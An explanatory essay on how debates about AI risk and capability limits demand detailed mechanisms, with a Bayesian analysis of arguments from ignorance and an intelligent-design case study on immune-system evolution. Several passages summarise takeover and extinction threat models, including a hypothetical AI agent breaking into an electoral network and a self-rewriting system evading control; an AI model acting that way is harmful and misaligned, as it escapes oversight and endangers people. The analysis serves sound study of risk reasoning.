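# Demands for detailed mechanisms in debates over AI risk and AI capability skepticism

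## What it means to ask for a mechanism

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence, people often ask each other for a mechanism, meaning the parts and steps by which a cause would produce an outcome. Some researchers forecast that advanced AI could take control away from humanity or kill everyone, and critics ask how exactly that would happen. Other people predict that AI will stop short of some human ability, and their opponents ask what exactly would stop it. Advocates of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things, have long asked biologists for step-by-step evolutionary pathways. In both biology and AI, these requests often get no full answer, and people then disagree about what they may conclude from that.

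In a typical exchange on internet forums about AI risk, a forecaster says that an AI able to improve itself will become far more capable than any human and will then defeat humanity. A critic asks how. The forecaster answers that the route doesn't matter because humanity loses anyway, much as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing the moves. If the critic keeps asking, the forecaster may offer an example, such as a weapon made of microscopic robots. The critic gives reasons to doubt microscopic robots, the only concrete mechanism on offer. The forecaster, whose forecast never depended on them, complains that the critic has missed the point, and the exchange starts again.

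In September 2026 the general press took up the critic's question of how AI would kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior member of Anthropic's staff, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent over the next ten years. Journalists asked how this would happen in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), as did Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, in Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026).

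### A mechanism for what?

Hubinger's 10 percent is a credence, which is how probable a person considers a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The claim here is an outcome claim, which states that something will or will not happen without specifying how.

The two sides have to agree on what the outcome is before anyone can explain it. People who quote a "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for a credence in AI catastrophe, mean different things by doom. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios reported, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. A takeover could leave everyone alive, and a terrorist with an AI-designed plague could kill everyone without any takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates levels of control, and people can lose it at a lower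 level while keeping it at the higher ones. A hospital whose staff no longer understand their scheduling software has lost some control, but nobody would call that a takeover. A critic who asks "how?" without settling which outcome is in dispute will probably get an explanation of a different one.

### The same question for skeptics and optimists

A capability limit claim is a claim that AI, or one kind of AI, cannot do a certain thing. For example, someone might claim that a language model, a system that learns to predict text, will never run a company by itself. The natural reply is to ask what would stop it from learning to. The skeptic can answer, as the forecaster did, that a person can expect an obstacle without being able to describe it.

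Walsh's article in Information Age makes one skeptical argument that names no barrier and another that does. Walsh writes that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans, is perhaps some distance away, since solving particular problems well is different from exceeding humans in every domain. This describes what AI has yet to do but not what would stop AI from doing it. Walsh does name barriers when discussing the old thought experiment of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips. The factories would need planning permission, interest groups would go to court, and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. The second argument is easier to assess, because readers can ask whether a superintelligence would obey planning rules.

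Optimists about capability are also asked how predicting text could produce reasoning. One answer is that text is full of the results of reasoning, so a system that predicts the last line of a proof well needs some process equivalent to following the proof. This sketch leaves out what happens inside the system. But people can know that a system does something long before anyone can give the steps. For example, Walsh notes in the same article that AI has solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics.

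Experts of every persuasion commonly leave causes unstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It sorted the premises behind 1,943 conclusions into types and marked which ones the speakers had left unstated. Speakers left out 32 percent of their causal claims, compared with about 9 percent of their claims about present facts and about 5 percent of their forecasts. They left out values and definitions even more often. The unstated premises are reconstructions that assume each speaker meant to be coherent, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the contrast is large enough to hold even if many of the reconstructions are wrong.

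Koçak and colleagues found that the two sides of the debate over existential risk from AI differ mainly over causes and forecasts. They compared Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The two agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Each supplies a mechanism, but for different things. LeCun describes a defense in which everyone's personal AI assistant filters out manipulative messages from other AI systems, as a spam filter would. Yampolskiy argues that safety can't be guaranteed, because a guarantee would require extremely complex software to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, and because a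 system that rewrites itself can always store parts of its code elsewhere. His argument explains why control would break down, but not what an uncontrolled system would do next.

In the same data, pessimists' conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimists' on 5.47, which gives little support to the idea that pessimists offer fewer reasons.

### Levels of detail

An answer to "how?" can stop at three places: at the outcome alone, at a broad route, or at a full sequence of steps.

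"This restaurant will close within five years" gives an outcome but no cause. A person can have good grounds for the forecast, such as the rate at which restaurants close, without knowing what will make this one close. The p(doom) figures that Axios collected also give only an outcome: 99.99 percent from Yampolskiy, about 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, gave 10 to 20 percent and added that any such estimate is a wild guess. The restaurant forecast rests on a record of past closures, but there is no record of AI takeovers, so the p(doom) figures have to rest on something else. Critics ask for a mechanism partly to find out what that is.

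A forecaster who gives a broad route names the kind of process and leaves out the particulars, for example by saying that the restaurant's rent will rise faster than its takings until the money runs out. For AI, journalists at Axios named two such routes, one in which people turn very powerful AI into a weapon and one in which they lose control of it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out a more careful version before criticizing it. That version is a chain of conditions, starting with the claim that if people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to pursue goals. The reasons given are that goal-directed behavior is worth money and that training may produce it unintentionally. A reader can dispute either reason, and neither depends on specifying a weapon or a date.

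A full sequence gives specific details at every step. For example, the landlord doubles the rent in March, the owner stops paying the fish supplier in May, and the bank calls in its loan in August. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) gives an AI example. A state instructs an autonomous AI agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent finds the electoral commission's network, breaks in, and locates the server that holds the voter registrations. It works out from stolen documents that the commission prints its rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the server and the backups eight days before. Dubber and Lazar conceded that in mid-2025 the part of the system that would coordinate these steps reliably was still only a technical possibility.

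A claim about an outcome covers every route to it. *Everything's normal until it's not* points out that a disaster is concrete when it happens, however abstract it looked beforehand. So anyone who predicts a takeover must think that there is some route to it, but need not back any one route. Suppose a forecaster sees ten possible routes, no two of which can both happen, and gives each a credence of 0.01. The forecaster's credence in the outcome is then 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. A critic asks for an example, the forecaster describes one route, and the critic proves it impossible. Nine routes remain, so the forecaster's credence should drop only to 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091. This small change is the basis for the complaint that the critic has missed the point.

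However, the calculation is only as reliable as the probabilities used in it. A forecaster who can't make even one route seem plausible has no obvious justification for assigning a probability of 0.01 to each of ten.

Walsh's list in Information Age shows how easily the levels get mixed up. Walsh ordered five extinction scenarios from most vague to most precise and argued that they also run from least to most probable. That may be true of two specific, competing scenarios, but it can't be true of a precise scenario and a vaguer claim that includes it, since "AI kills everyone somehow" is at least as probable as "AI kills everyone with a virus". The vaguest entry on the list is the reply that humans could no more foresee a superintelligence's method than a dog could imagine thermonuclear war. This entry belongs at the probable end if it means "by some method or other", but Walsh could rank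 it low if it means "by a method no human has thought of", which is a separate route.

Forecasters therefore have a good reason to leave out detail. *Set Sail For Fail?* applies this reasoning to arguments and recommends using the fewest premises that will establish the conclusion. It argues that artificial general intelligence could be dangerous even if it can improve itself only a little, so doubts about runaway self-improvement don't undermine its case.

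An account's level of detail is separate from how firmly its author endorses it. A how-possibly account describes a way something could happen without claiming that it did or will happen that way. The philosopher William Dray introduced the idea in 1957, in response to Carl Hempel's view that explaining an event means showing that it had to occur. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives how-possibly accounts of ways all or almost all humans might die, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

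*How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. The explanation must also relieve an "imaginative frustration", so that the person who asked can picture the thing happening. A critic who says "I just don't see how" is reporting such a frustration, and may want this kind of explanation. But being able to picture an event doesn't give someone much more reason to expect it, and a published takeover scenario can be both vivid and improbable.

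### Reasons for asking

People ask "how exactly?" to test whether a claim is true, to decide what to do about it, or to win a debate, and they rarely say which.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization, asked for a mechanism in order to test the claim that AI could cause human extinction. He described the result in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to describe one. Even the world's entire stockpile of more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone if AI could also reach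 the communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide might also come close. The team concluded that extinction by AI would be immensely hard to bring about, but that it is not absurd to say it could happen.

This was a real test because it could have gone either way, but success would show more than failure. A scenario that holds up shows that a route exists, whereas three people failing to find a route would not have shown that there is none.

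In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that the means of killing hardly matter. It argued that an AI with control over people could kill them even with low technology, as historical genocides show, and would have billions of years to do so. If that is right, the mechanism worth asking for is how an AI would gain control. Vermeer's team listed control over key physical systems and the ability to persuade humans to help among the things an AI would need. But that list doesn't explain how an AI would acquire them, and the Observatory's reply assumes that it already has.

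Officials and engineers ask for a mechanism because they have to decide what to do. Dubber and Lazar complain that AI safety researchers mostly show that catastrophe is conceivable and give no guidance for action, which lets people conclude that everyone can wait for clearer signs. This is a fair complaint about bare probabilities, since a network engineer can't act on a p(doom). But it doesn't follow that everyone can wait. A credence of 0.1 in catastrophe is a reason to do something even when the route is unknown, and some measures, such as a duty on developers to assess and mitigate loss-of-control threats, don't depend on the route. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point to California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both include this duty.

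Vermeer accepted that extinction is possible but still rejected a halt to AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits. The article in Scientific American recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the potent gases, better pandemic surveillance and investment in AI safety research. The proposals on gases and pandemics come directly from the routes to extinction the team had examined. Such detail is useful because it suggests specific precautions, but it is also dangerous because people who have blocked the pathways they heard about may believe that they have solved the problem.

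Some people ask for a mechanism in order to win the argument. In the newspaper column *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg asked Google's AI model Gemini that question and got back four broad routes. Steinberg answered the first with "Again, how?" and most of the others by remarking that the world already has such troubles, then listed earlier scares that humanity has outlived, from atomic war to a new ice age. The column is comic and shouldn't be read as a risk assessment. But people also argue this way seriously, and it always works, because no account of a future event is complete and the questioner can always ask for more detail. Forecasters can do the same to skeptics by asking why engineers couldn't get around whatever barrier the skeptics name.

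An answer that serves one of these purposes can be worthless for another. An electoral commission that read Dubber and Lazar's example would learn to keep its own paper copy of the voter rolls. But the example is weak evidence about AI takeover, since a country losing its voter database falls far short of humanity losing control of its future. A sound general argument for a high credence in takeover would be stronger evidence, but it wouldn't help the commission. Either might fail to persuade an audience, since listeners can dispute the example's details and may want details that the general argument lacks.

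When a forecaster or skeptic offers no mechanism, it is hard to decide whether that silence should lower a listener's credence in the claim, and by how much. The speaker may have no mechanism in mind. But some forecasters keep quiet because they fear that publishing a route would help somebody follow it. Others think any single story would almost certainly be wrong in its details, and many speakers leave out causes they find obvious. A listener cannot tell from the silence alone which explanation applies, and they bear very differently on whether the claim is true.

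## How much a missing explanation should change a probability

How much a missing mechanism should lower a claim's probability depends on how likely researchers were to have found one by now if the claim were true. If they almost certainly would have, its absence is strong evidence against the claim, but if nobody could have found one yet, whether or not the claim is true, its absence is almost no evidence. Most claims about AI fall between these cases, and a short formula helps to place them.

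### When ignorance is a reason

Someone makes an argument from ignorance when they conclude that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. Two examples are "Nobody can explain how AI would take over, so it won't" and "Nobody can name a barrier to AI progress, so there isn't one."

The philosopher John Locke described the argument from ignorance in the seventeenth century, and logic textbooks still list it as a fallacy. Their stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But people also argue this way every day without going wrong. *Arguments from Ignorance* (Walton, 1995) discusses ordinary conversations in which the argument is appropriate, and misuses such as the Salem witch trials. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) repeats one of Walton's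 examples. A traveler wants to know whether the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle stops at Hatfield, doesn't find Hatfield on the timetable, and concludes that the train doesn't stop there.

The traveler assumes, without saying so, that if the claim were true, they would have evidence for it. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens 2011) draws this premise out of Walton's work. The premise holds for Hatfield because timetables list every stop. The corresponding premise about ghosts is that if ghosts did not exist, somebody would have proved it by now, and there is no reason to believe that.

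Outside cases like timetables, we can seldom be certain that evidence would have turned up if it existed, so we have to estimate how probable that was. The argument that a drug is safe because trials found no side effects is strong if the trials would probably have detected them, and weak if they tested six people for a week. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. The argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't has the same structure as many convincing arguments. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) attributes its weakness to its content, because our tests are bad at detecting ghosts and most people already thought ghosts improbable.

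Ordinary readers seem to judge such arguments roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on subjects such as privatizing public transport and rate from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should now be. Arguments that something was the case averaged only slightly higher than arguments that it wasn't (4.53 against 4.27), while arguments from a reliable source averaged much higher than those from an unreliable one (5.58 against 3.21). In a second experiment, readers were more willing to conclude that a book was on the library shelf because the catalogue didn't say it was missing (6.16) than to conclude that it wasn't there because the catalogue didn't say it was there (4.0). By the textbook account, the higher-rated inference is the worse one, because it has the same form as the ghost argument. These ratings only show what people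 find convincing, and people could all be mistaken, so the case for treating the matter as one of probability rests on the arithmetic.

### The rule for a missing account

Let *a* be the chance that people would have found a good account of the mechanism by now if the claim is true, and let *b* be the chance that they would have found an equally convincing account if it is false. The likelihood ratio for a missing account is then (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), which is the probability of having found no account if the claim is true divided by the probability of having found none if it is false.

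Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20 percent means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. When nobody has found an account,

new odds = old odds × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*).

When somebody has found one, the multiplier is *a*/*b* instead. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

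The timetable is close to the extreme case where *a* = 1, the multiplier is zero, and a missing account refutes the claim. If *a* and *b* are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the credence should not change.

People who ask for mechanisms tend to think about *a* and forget *b*, even though a false claim can have a convincing explanation. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed those beats, so the mechanism looked sound. But when a large trial compared the drugs with a placebo, more of the patients on the drugs died. False claims acquire convincing explanations partly because believers look for them, and partly because an explanation only has to fit what its audience already knows. Broad routes are especially easy to produce, as the four that Steinberg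 got from Gemini show.

Leaving *b* out amounts to setting it to zero, which would make any convincing account proof of the claim. It also makes a missing account count too heavily against the claim. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is zero, the multiplier for a missing account is 0.1. But if false claims of the same kind get convincing accounts 80 percent of the time, *b* is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

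Both chances depend on what counts as a good account, and the standard has to be the same for both. A critic who will accept only a full, dated sequence of steps has chosen a standard that hardly anyone could meet even for a true claim. That makes *a* very small, so the critic learns very little when nobody meets the standard. If the critic would accept a broad route, the standard is easier to meet, but it is easier to meet for false claims too.

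### Two claims that start at 20 percent

If 1,000 claims each have a well-judged credence of 20 percent, about 200 are true and 800 are false. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, people will find good accounts for 180 of the true claims and convincing accounts for 240 of the false ones. That leaves 580 claims without an account, of which 20 are true, so the credence in any one of them should fall from 20 percent to about 3.4 percent. Of the 420 claims that have an account, 180 are true, or about 43 percent, so even these are more likely to be false than true.

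Now suppose *a* is only 0.3 and *b* is 0.2. Then 140 true claims and 640 false ones lack an account, so the credence falls only to 140/780, or about 18 percent. Finding an account would raise it to 60/220, or about 27 percent.

In both cases, the credence would rise if someone found an account, and it falls when nobody does. One change requires the other because the starting credence is the average of the possible final credences, weighted by their probabilities. In the first case, a 42 percent chance of ending at 43 percent and a 58 percent chance of ending at 3.4 percent average out to 20 percent. Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, gives the general result that a theory raises the probability of some observation if and only if it lowers the probability of another. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls a version of this the "risk principle",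 because an experiment that could support a hypothesis must also be able to count against it.

When few people expected an explanation, its absence should lower a claim's probability only slightly, but finding one can raise the probability a lot. The third row below shows such a case.

| *a* | *b* | Credence if nobody finds an account | Credence if somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.4% | 43% |
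| 0.3 | 0.2 | 18% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 15% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 25% | 11% |

The odd-looking last row could describe a claim whose supporters make up many explanations, while the real mechanism, if there is one, is hard to discover. Someone who thinks *b* is larger than *a* should be mildly suspicious of a convincing account.

This arithmetic constrains both sides of the AI debate. A forecaster who would present a good takeover scenario as support for the forecast has to accept that the lack of one counts against it, though perhaps only slightly. A critic who dismisses every scenario as science fiction that anyone could have written is saying that *a* and *b* are about equal, and so can't also treat the lack of a scenario as a reason for disbelief. The same applies to someone who predicts that AI will stop short of some ability, and to opponents who would dismiss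 any barrier that person named.

### How hard people have looked

Most disagreements about a missing account are about *a*. Estimating *a* means asking how many people searched for one, what tools they had, how long they spent, and whether the knowledge they needed existed.

*Arguing from Ignorance* (Cummings, 2020) sets two conditions for a sound argument from ignorance: the available knowledge must contain everything relevant to the question, and people must have searched it as fully as they reasonably could. For example, a finding of no hepatitis A among restaurant workers is stronger evidence if investigators read the test results of all 10,000 people tested than if they read only 2,500 of them, and stronger if epidemiologists read the results than if astrophysicists did.

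Two brain diseases of farm animals show that a lack of evidence means more when there has been time for evidence to appear. Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, describes a 1987 study that found no evidence that scrapie, a disease of sheep, could pass to humans. The investigators had completed a 15-year study in France and reviewed the world literature, so they had a good chance of seeing transmission if it happened. When BSE, or mad cow disease, appeared in British cattle, officials also told the public that there was no evidence it could pass to humans. But diseases of this type take years to show symptoms, so in the first months there would have been no evidence even if people were catching it. People were at risk, and some later died.

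For mechanisms, a gap in background knowledge is the equivalent of a long incubation period. People who stop searching too early can miss an explanation that later research supplies, as happened with the evolution of the immune system. An explanation that depends on how future AI systems work may be impossible to find now, however many people look for it. Researchers can experiment on existing models, so they have a much better chance of finding out why one of those can't do something. This makes *a* higher for most claims about the limits of present systems than for claims about takeover by future ones.

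Stephens notes that a person who never looks for bear tracks around a cabin will see none whether or not a bear has visited, and so learns nothing from not seeing any. The same goes for someone who says "I've never heard a mechanism for that" without having read what researchers wrote. That person's ignorance is much weaker evidence that no mechanism exists than a failed search by specialists would be.

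Stephens also imagines a friend at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks, and forecasters who withhold dangerous details are a little like this friend. Suppose that *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, as before, but people publish only a third of the accounts they find. Someone who reads only published work should then use 0.3 and 0.1, so finding no account lowers a credence of 20 percent to about 16 percent instead of 3.4 percent. However, a forecaster with no account can also claim to be hiding one. Listeners can check that claim against how forecasters behave elsewhere. Several have published detailed accounts of AI catastrophe, so secrecy can only partly explain why other accounts are missing.

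It also helps to test whether the people searching for an explanation would find one if it existed. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, describes a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing and suspects the store has no durians, but sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. Smelling the mandarin shows that they would have smelled a durian too. A comparable test for AI forecasting would give analysts the information people had before a past disaster and measure how often they describe the route it took. If they usually miss it, their failure to describe a route to AI takeover is only weak evidence that none exists.

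### Why ten failures may count as one

Critics often point out that many people have tried to explain a claim and all have failed. How much these repeated failures should lower the claim's probability depends on whether they had a common cause.

Suppose each search has a 40 percent chance of finding a good account of a certain claim if the claim is true. If ten searches are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so *a*, the chance that at least one succeeds, is about 0.994. Now suppose that all ten groups use the same method, and that there is a 50 percent chance the method can find the account at all. If it can, each group has an 80 percent chance of success, and otherwise they all fail. Each group still has a 40 percent chance of success (0.5 × 0.8), but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is just under 50 percent, and adding more groups that use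 the same method would never raise it above 50 percent.

With *b* at 0.2 for the whole effort, a credence of 20 percent falls to about 0.2 percent if the searches are independent, but only to about 13.5 percent if they share the method. Ten similar failures are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem. One search by people with different training and tools could add more evidence than another fifty of the same kind. A second team with the same expertise and list of weapons as Vermeer's team at RAND would mostly have repeated its work.

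Real searches also raise *b*, because the longer people look for an account of a false claim, the more likely they are to come up with a convincing one. Suppose one search has a 30 percent chance of finding an account if the claim is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. A success then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 6. With ten independent searches, the chances of at least one success are about 97 and 40 percent, so knowing that at least one succeeded multiplies the odds by only about 2.4. A scenario that took thousands of people many years to produce is therefore weaker evidence than one that the first person to try came up with.

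Someone who has already lowered their credence because nobody has an account shouldn't lower it again just because a critic repeats the point. A further drop is justified only if more searching also fails to produce an account. Suppose another year of work raises *a* from 0.3 to 0.4 and *b* from 0.2 to 0.25, and still nobody has an account. The credence, which had already fallen from 20 percent to 18, should then fall to about 17.

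A search for a mechanism seldom finds nothing. It often produces a partial account, or one that fails at a particular step, and a probability estimate should reflect all of what was found. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes this point about fossils. Finding a fossil intermediate between two species supports the hypothesis that they share an ancestor, and finding none counts against it a little. But an expedition that digs up other fossils should consider those too, and they may or may not count against common ancestry. Similarly, suppose researchers can explain how an AI could break into a computer network but not how it could gain lasting control of a country. Recording this as "no mechanism" would discard the part they can explain. A listener should instead ask how likely this mixed result would be if the takeover claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

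### Moons before telescopes

A missing explanation should sometimes change a probability very little, as in a case raised during an exchange about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, had replied to a blogger's review of the book. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked readers to imagine someone claiming, before telescopes existed, that the planets are other worlds and that many have moons. The person gives a bad philosophical argument that doesn't convince the listener. The commenter said the listener would be wrong to count "lack of proof" as a reason against the claim.

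In this example, *a* and *b* were both close to zero. Nobody without a telescope could have seen the moons of Jupiter, so people would have lacked evidence of them whether or not they existed. The multiplier is therefore about 1, and a listener who thought the claim 1 percent likely beforehand should still think it about 1 percent likely afterward. That listener should justify their disbelief by saying that the claim seemed improbable from the start, not by pointing to the missing proof.

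Once astronomers had telescopes, failing to see a moon became evidence against its existence. Galileo found four moons around Jupiter in 1610, while astronomers who searched around Venus with better and better instruments found no real moon, which is good evidence that Venus has none. Telescopes also raised *b*, since Giovanni Cassini and several later astronomers reported seeing a moon of Venus that doesn't exist.

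Another participant objected that a book by leading experts should contain the best arguments for its thesis, so if it fails to convince, that is itself a reason for doubt. This is partly right, because *a* is higher for a whole book than for a passing remark. The commenter had already accepted that missing evidence counts when the claim predicts evidence. But the commenter also described the book as a short introduction for the general public and said that no single book on a controversial subject should leave a reader extremely confident. If so, many careful readers would remain unconvinced even if the thesis were true, and their doubts are only weak evidence against the thesis.

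Different starting credences often cause disagreements that people attribute to the missing account. Suppose two listeners agree that *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3. If one starts at 1 percent and the other at 50 percent, they end at about 0.14 percent and 12.5 percent. They agree about how much the missing account matters, and they still disagree about the claim only because they started with different credences.

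### If the numbers are guesses

Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for AI takeover, and one objection is that people can choose whatever values give the answer they want. Strevens raises this problem about fossils. How likely an expedition is to find a fossil of an intermediate species, if the species existed, depends on where it lived, what its habits were, what ate it and whether its bones survived. Scientists disagree about all of these. They can agree that finding nothing counts against the species having existed, but not by how much. Sober thinks a failed search of this kind is usually only weak evidence. Strevens argues that agreement on the direction is worthless without some agreement on the size, because scientists still couldn't tell whether the species never existed or they hadn't looked hard enough.

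This is a serious objection to quoting 3.4 percent as though someone had measured it. But people who can't agree on a number can often agree on a range, and a range can be enough. If everyone accepts that *a* is at most 0.3, the multiplier is at least 0.7 whatever *b* is, and a credence of 20 percent can't fall below about 15. Anyone who still wants to dismiss the claim must argue that *a* is higher or give a reason other than the missing mechanism. If everyone accepts that *a* is at least 0.9 and *b* at most 0.5, the same 20 percent falls to about 5 percent or less. Whether 5 percent justifies precautions is a separate question that depends on the stakes.

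The rule also makes the disagreement easier to investigate. Suppose two people start from the same credence but end at 3.4 and 18 percent because their values of *a* are 0.9 and 0.3. They mostly disagree about whether somebody would have worked out the mechanism by now, though they may seem to disagree about AI in general. They can look up who has tried, what those people knew about the systems, and how often similar efforts have succeeded for claims that turned out to be true.

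## Intelligent design and the demand for detailed evolutionary pathways

In 1996 a critic of evolutionary theory said that attempts to explain how one part of the immune system evolved would end in frustration. Biologists have since had three decades to find an explanation, so the case shows how strong an argument the missing mechanism was at the time, and what happened to the demand for one once evidence began to arrive.

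### An organ that small steps could not build

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that his theory of evolution by natural selection would "absolutely break down" if someone demonstrated that a complex organ could not possibly have formed through many small, successive changes. To meet this test, a critic has to show that no gradual route exists, not just that nobody has found one.

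The philosopher Dawes observed in *What is Wrong with Intelligent Design?* (2007) that much of the literature on intelligent design tries to defeat Darwin's theory rather than demonstrate design. The best-known attempt is *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) by Michael Behe, a biochemist at Lehigh University. Behe called a system irreducibly complex if it has several well-matched parts that contribute to a basic function, and removing any one of them makes it stop working. Natural selection can only preserve what already works. Behe argued that a precursor lacking a part would not work, so selection could not have built the system directly, one part at a time. His examples included the flagellum that some bacteria swim with, the chain of reactions that clots blood, and the immune system.

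In a chapter called "Publish or Perish", Behe also complained that biologists had not described in the scientific literature how such systems evolved. He concluded that the theory of Darwinian molecular evolution "has not published, and so it should perish".

These two arguments need different kinds of support. If irreducible complexity rules out every gradual route, it refutes Darwin's theory no matter what biologists have published. The complaint about the literature is an argument from ignorance, so its strength depends on how likely biologists were to have found a route by 1996 if one existed.

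A well-known gap in the argument from irreducible complexity is that a precursor that can't do a system's present job may do a different one. Miller makes this reply in *Ken Miller's Guest Post, Part Two* for blood clotting, the flagellum and the immune system, whose parts have useful functions of their own. Fossils show a simple case, in which jaw bones of early relatives of mammals became the small bones of the middle ear. A part can also start out merely helpful and become indispensable once other parts depend on it. Some of the systems are also less fragile than Behe supposed. Blood still clots in dolphins and whales, which lack one component of the usual chain, and in puffer fish, which lack three.

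Behe conceded in 2001 that the definition had a defect, because it describes what happens when someone removes a part from a finished system, whereas evolution has to bring the parts together. His defenders add that he never denied that parts could have other uses. DeWolf, West and Luskin (2007), in *Intelligent Design Will Survive Kitzmiller v. Dover*, argue that the real question is whether the whole system could have come together step by step. All three were affiliated with the Discovery Institute, the main organization promoting intelligent design. Their reading makes Behe's position more reasonable but also weaker. If parts can have other uses, a gradual route may look unlikely, but nobody has shown that it is impossible. More of the case then rests on the complaint that biologists hadn't described such a route.

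That complaint was largely accurate in 1996. DeWolf and colleagues quote the biochemist James Shapiro, who wrote that year that there were "no detailed Darwinian accounts" of how any fundamental biochemical system evolved, only wishful speculations. Franklin Harold, a biochemist who rejects intelligent design, said nearly the same in 2001.

### Enzymes from a piece of mobile DNA

Humans can make antibodies against far more kinds of germs than they have genes, because developing white blood cells shuffle their DNA. Two enzymes, RAG1 and RAG2, cut the DNA beside short gene segments, each marked by a short signal sequence next to it. The cell then joins a few segments into a new gene for an antibody or a similar receptor. Biologists call this process V(D)J recombination, after the variable, diversity and joining segments.

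Behe argued that the enzymes, signals and segments would each have been useless without the other two, and that the three could not have appeared at once. He wrote that the literature had "no answers" about the immune system's origin and that the system's complexity "dooms all Darwinian explanations to frustration".

Biologists had already suggested in 1979 that the shuffling system came from a transposon, a piece of DNA that can move from one place in a genome to another, but they had little evidence for this. Many transposons carry a gene for an enzyme that cuts them out, and have sequences at both ends that the enzyme recognizes. If one landed in the middle of a gene for an immune receptor, it would split the gene into segments, and the gene would work again only after the enzyme had cut the transposon out. Over time, the enzyme could become RAG and the transposon's ends could become the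 signals. On this account, the enzyme and its signals arrived together, already working, and created the segments by splitting the gene, so the three ingredients did not have to come together by chance.

Behe knew of a 1994 paper that proposed this and compared it to a jump in the cardboard box that Calvin and Hobbes, the comic-strip boy and toy tiger, use for fantasy trips. *Immunology in the Spotlight at the Dover 'Intelligent Design' Trial* (Bottaro, Inlay and Matzke, 2006) recounts how supporting evidence soon followed. In 1996 researchers reported that V(D)J recombination and the movement of transposons are chemically similar. In 1998 two teams showed that RAG proteins in a test tube can still insert DNA into a new place, as a transposon's enzyme does. By 2003 other teams had seen this happen in living cells.

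Another, riskier prediction of the hypothesis was that other animals might still carry transposons related to the one that gave rise to RAG. In 2005 Vladimir Kapitonov and Jerzy Jurka found, in invertebrates, a family of transposons that carry a relative of RAG1 and have ends resembling the signal sequences. *Uncovering the Ancient Source of Immune System Variety* (2005), a summary published with the discovery, noted that proof of the transposon theory had been elusive until then.

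The origin of RAG2 was still unexplained, because nobody had found a transposon carrying relatives of both RAG1 and RAG2. Kapitonov and Koonin (2015), in *Evolution of the RAG1-RAG2 locus*, described such transposons in a sea urchin, a starfish and an oyster. In 2016 researchers reported another, ProtoRAG, which could still move, in the lancelet, a small fishlike animal without a backbone. *New Genes Born-In or Invading Vertebrate Genomes* gives the current model, in which a transposon with a relative of RAG1 picked up a relative of RAG2, and a descendant of that transposon later landed in a receptor gene in an early jawed vertebrate. Further changes suppressed its ability to move.

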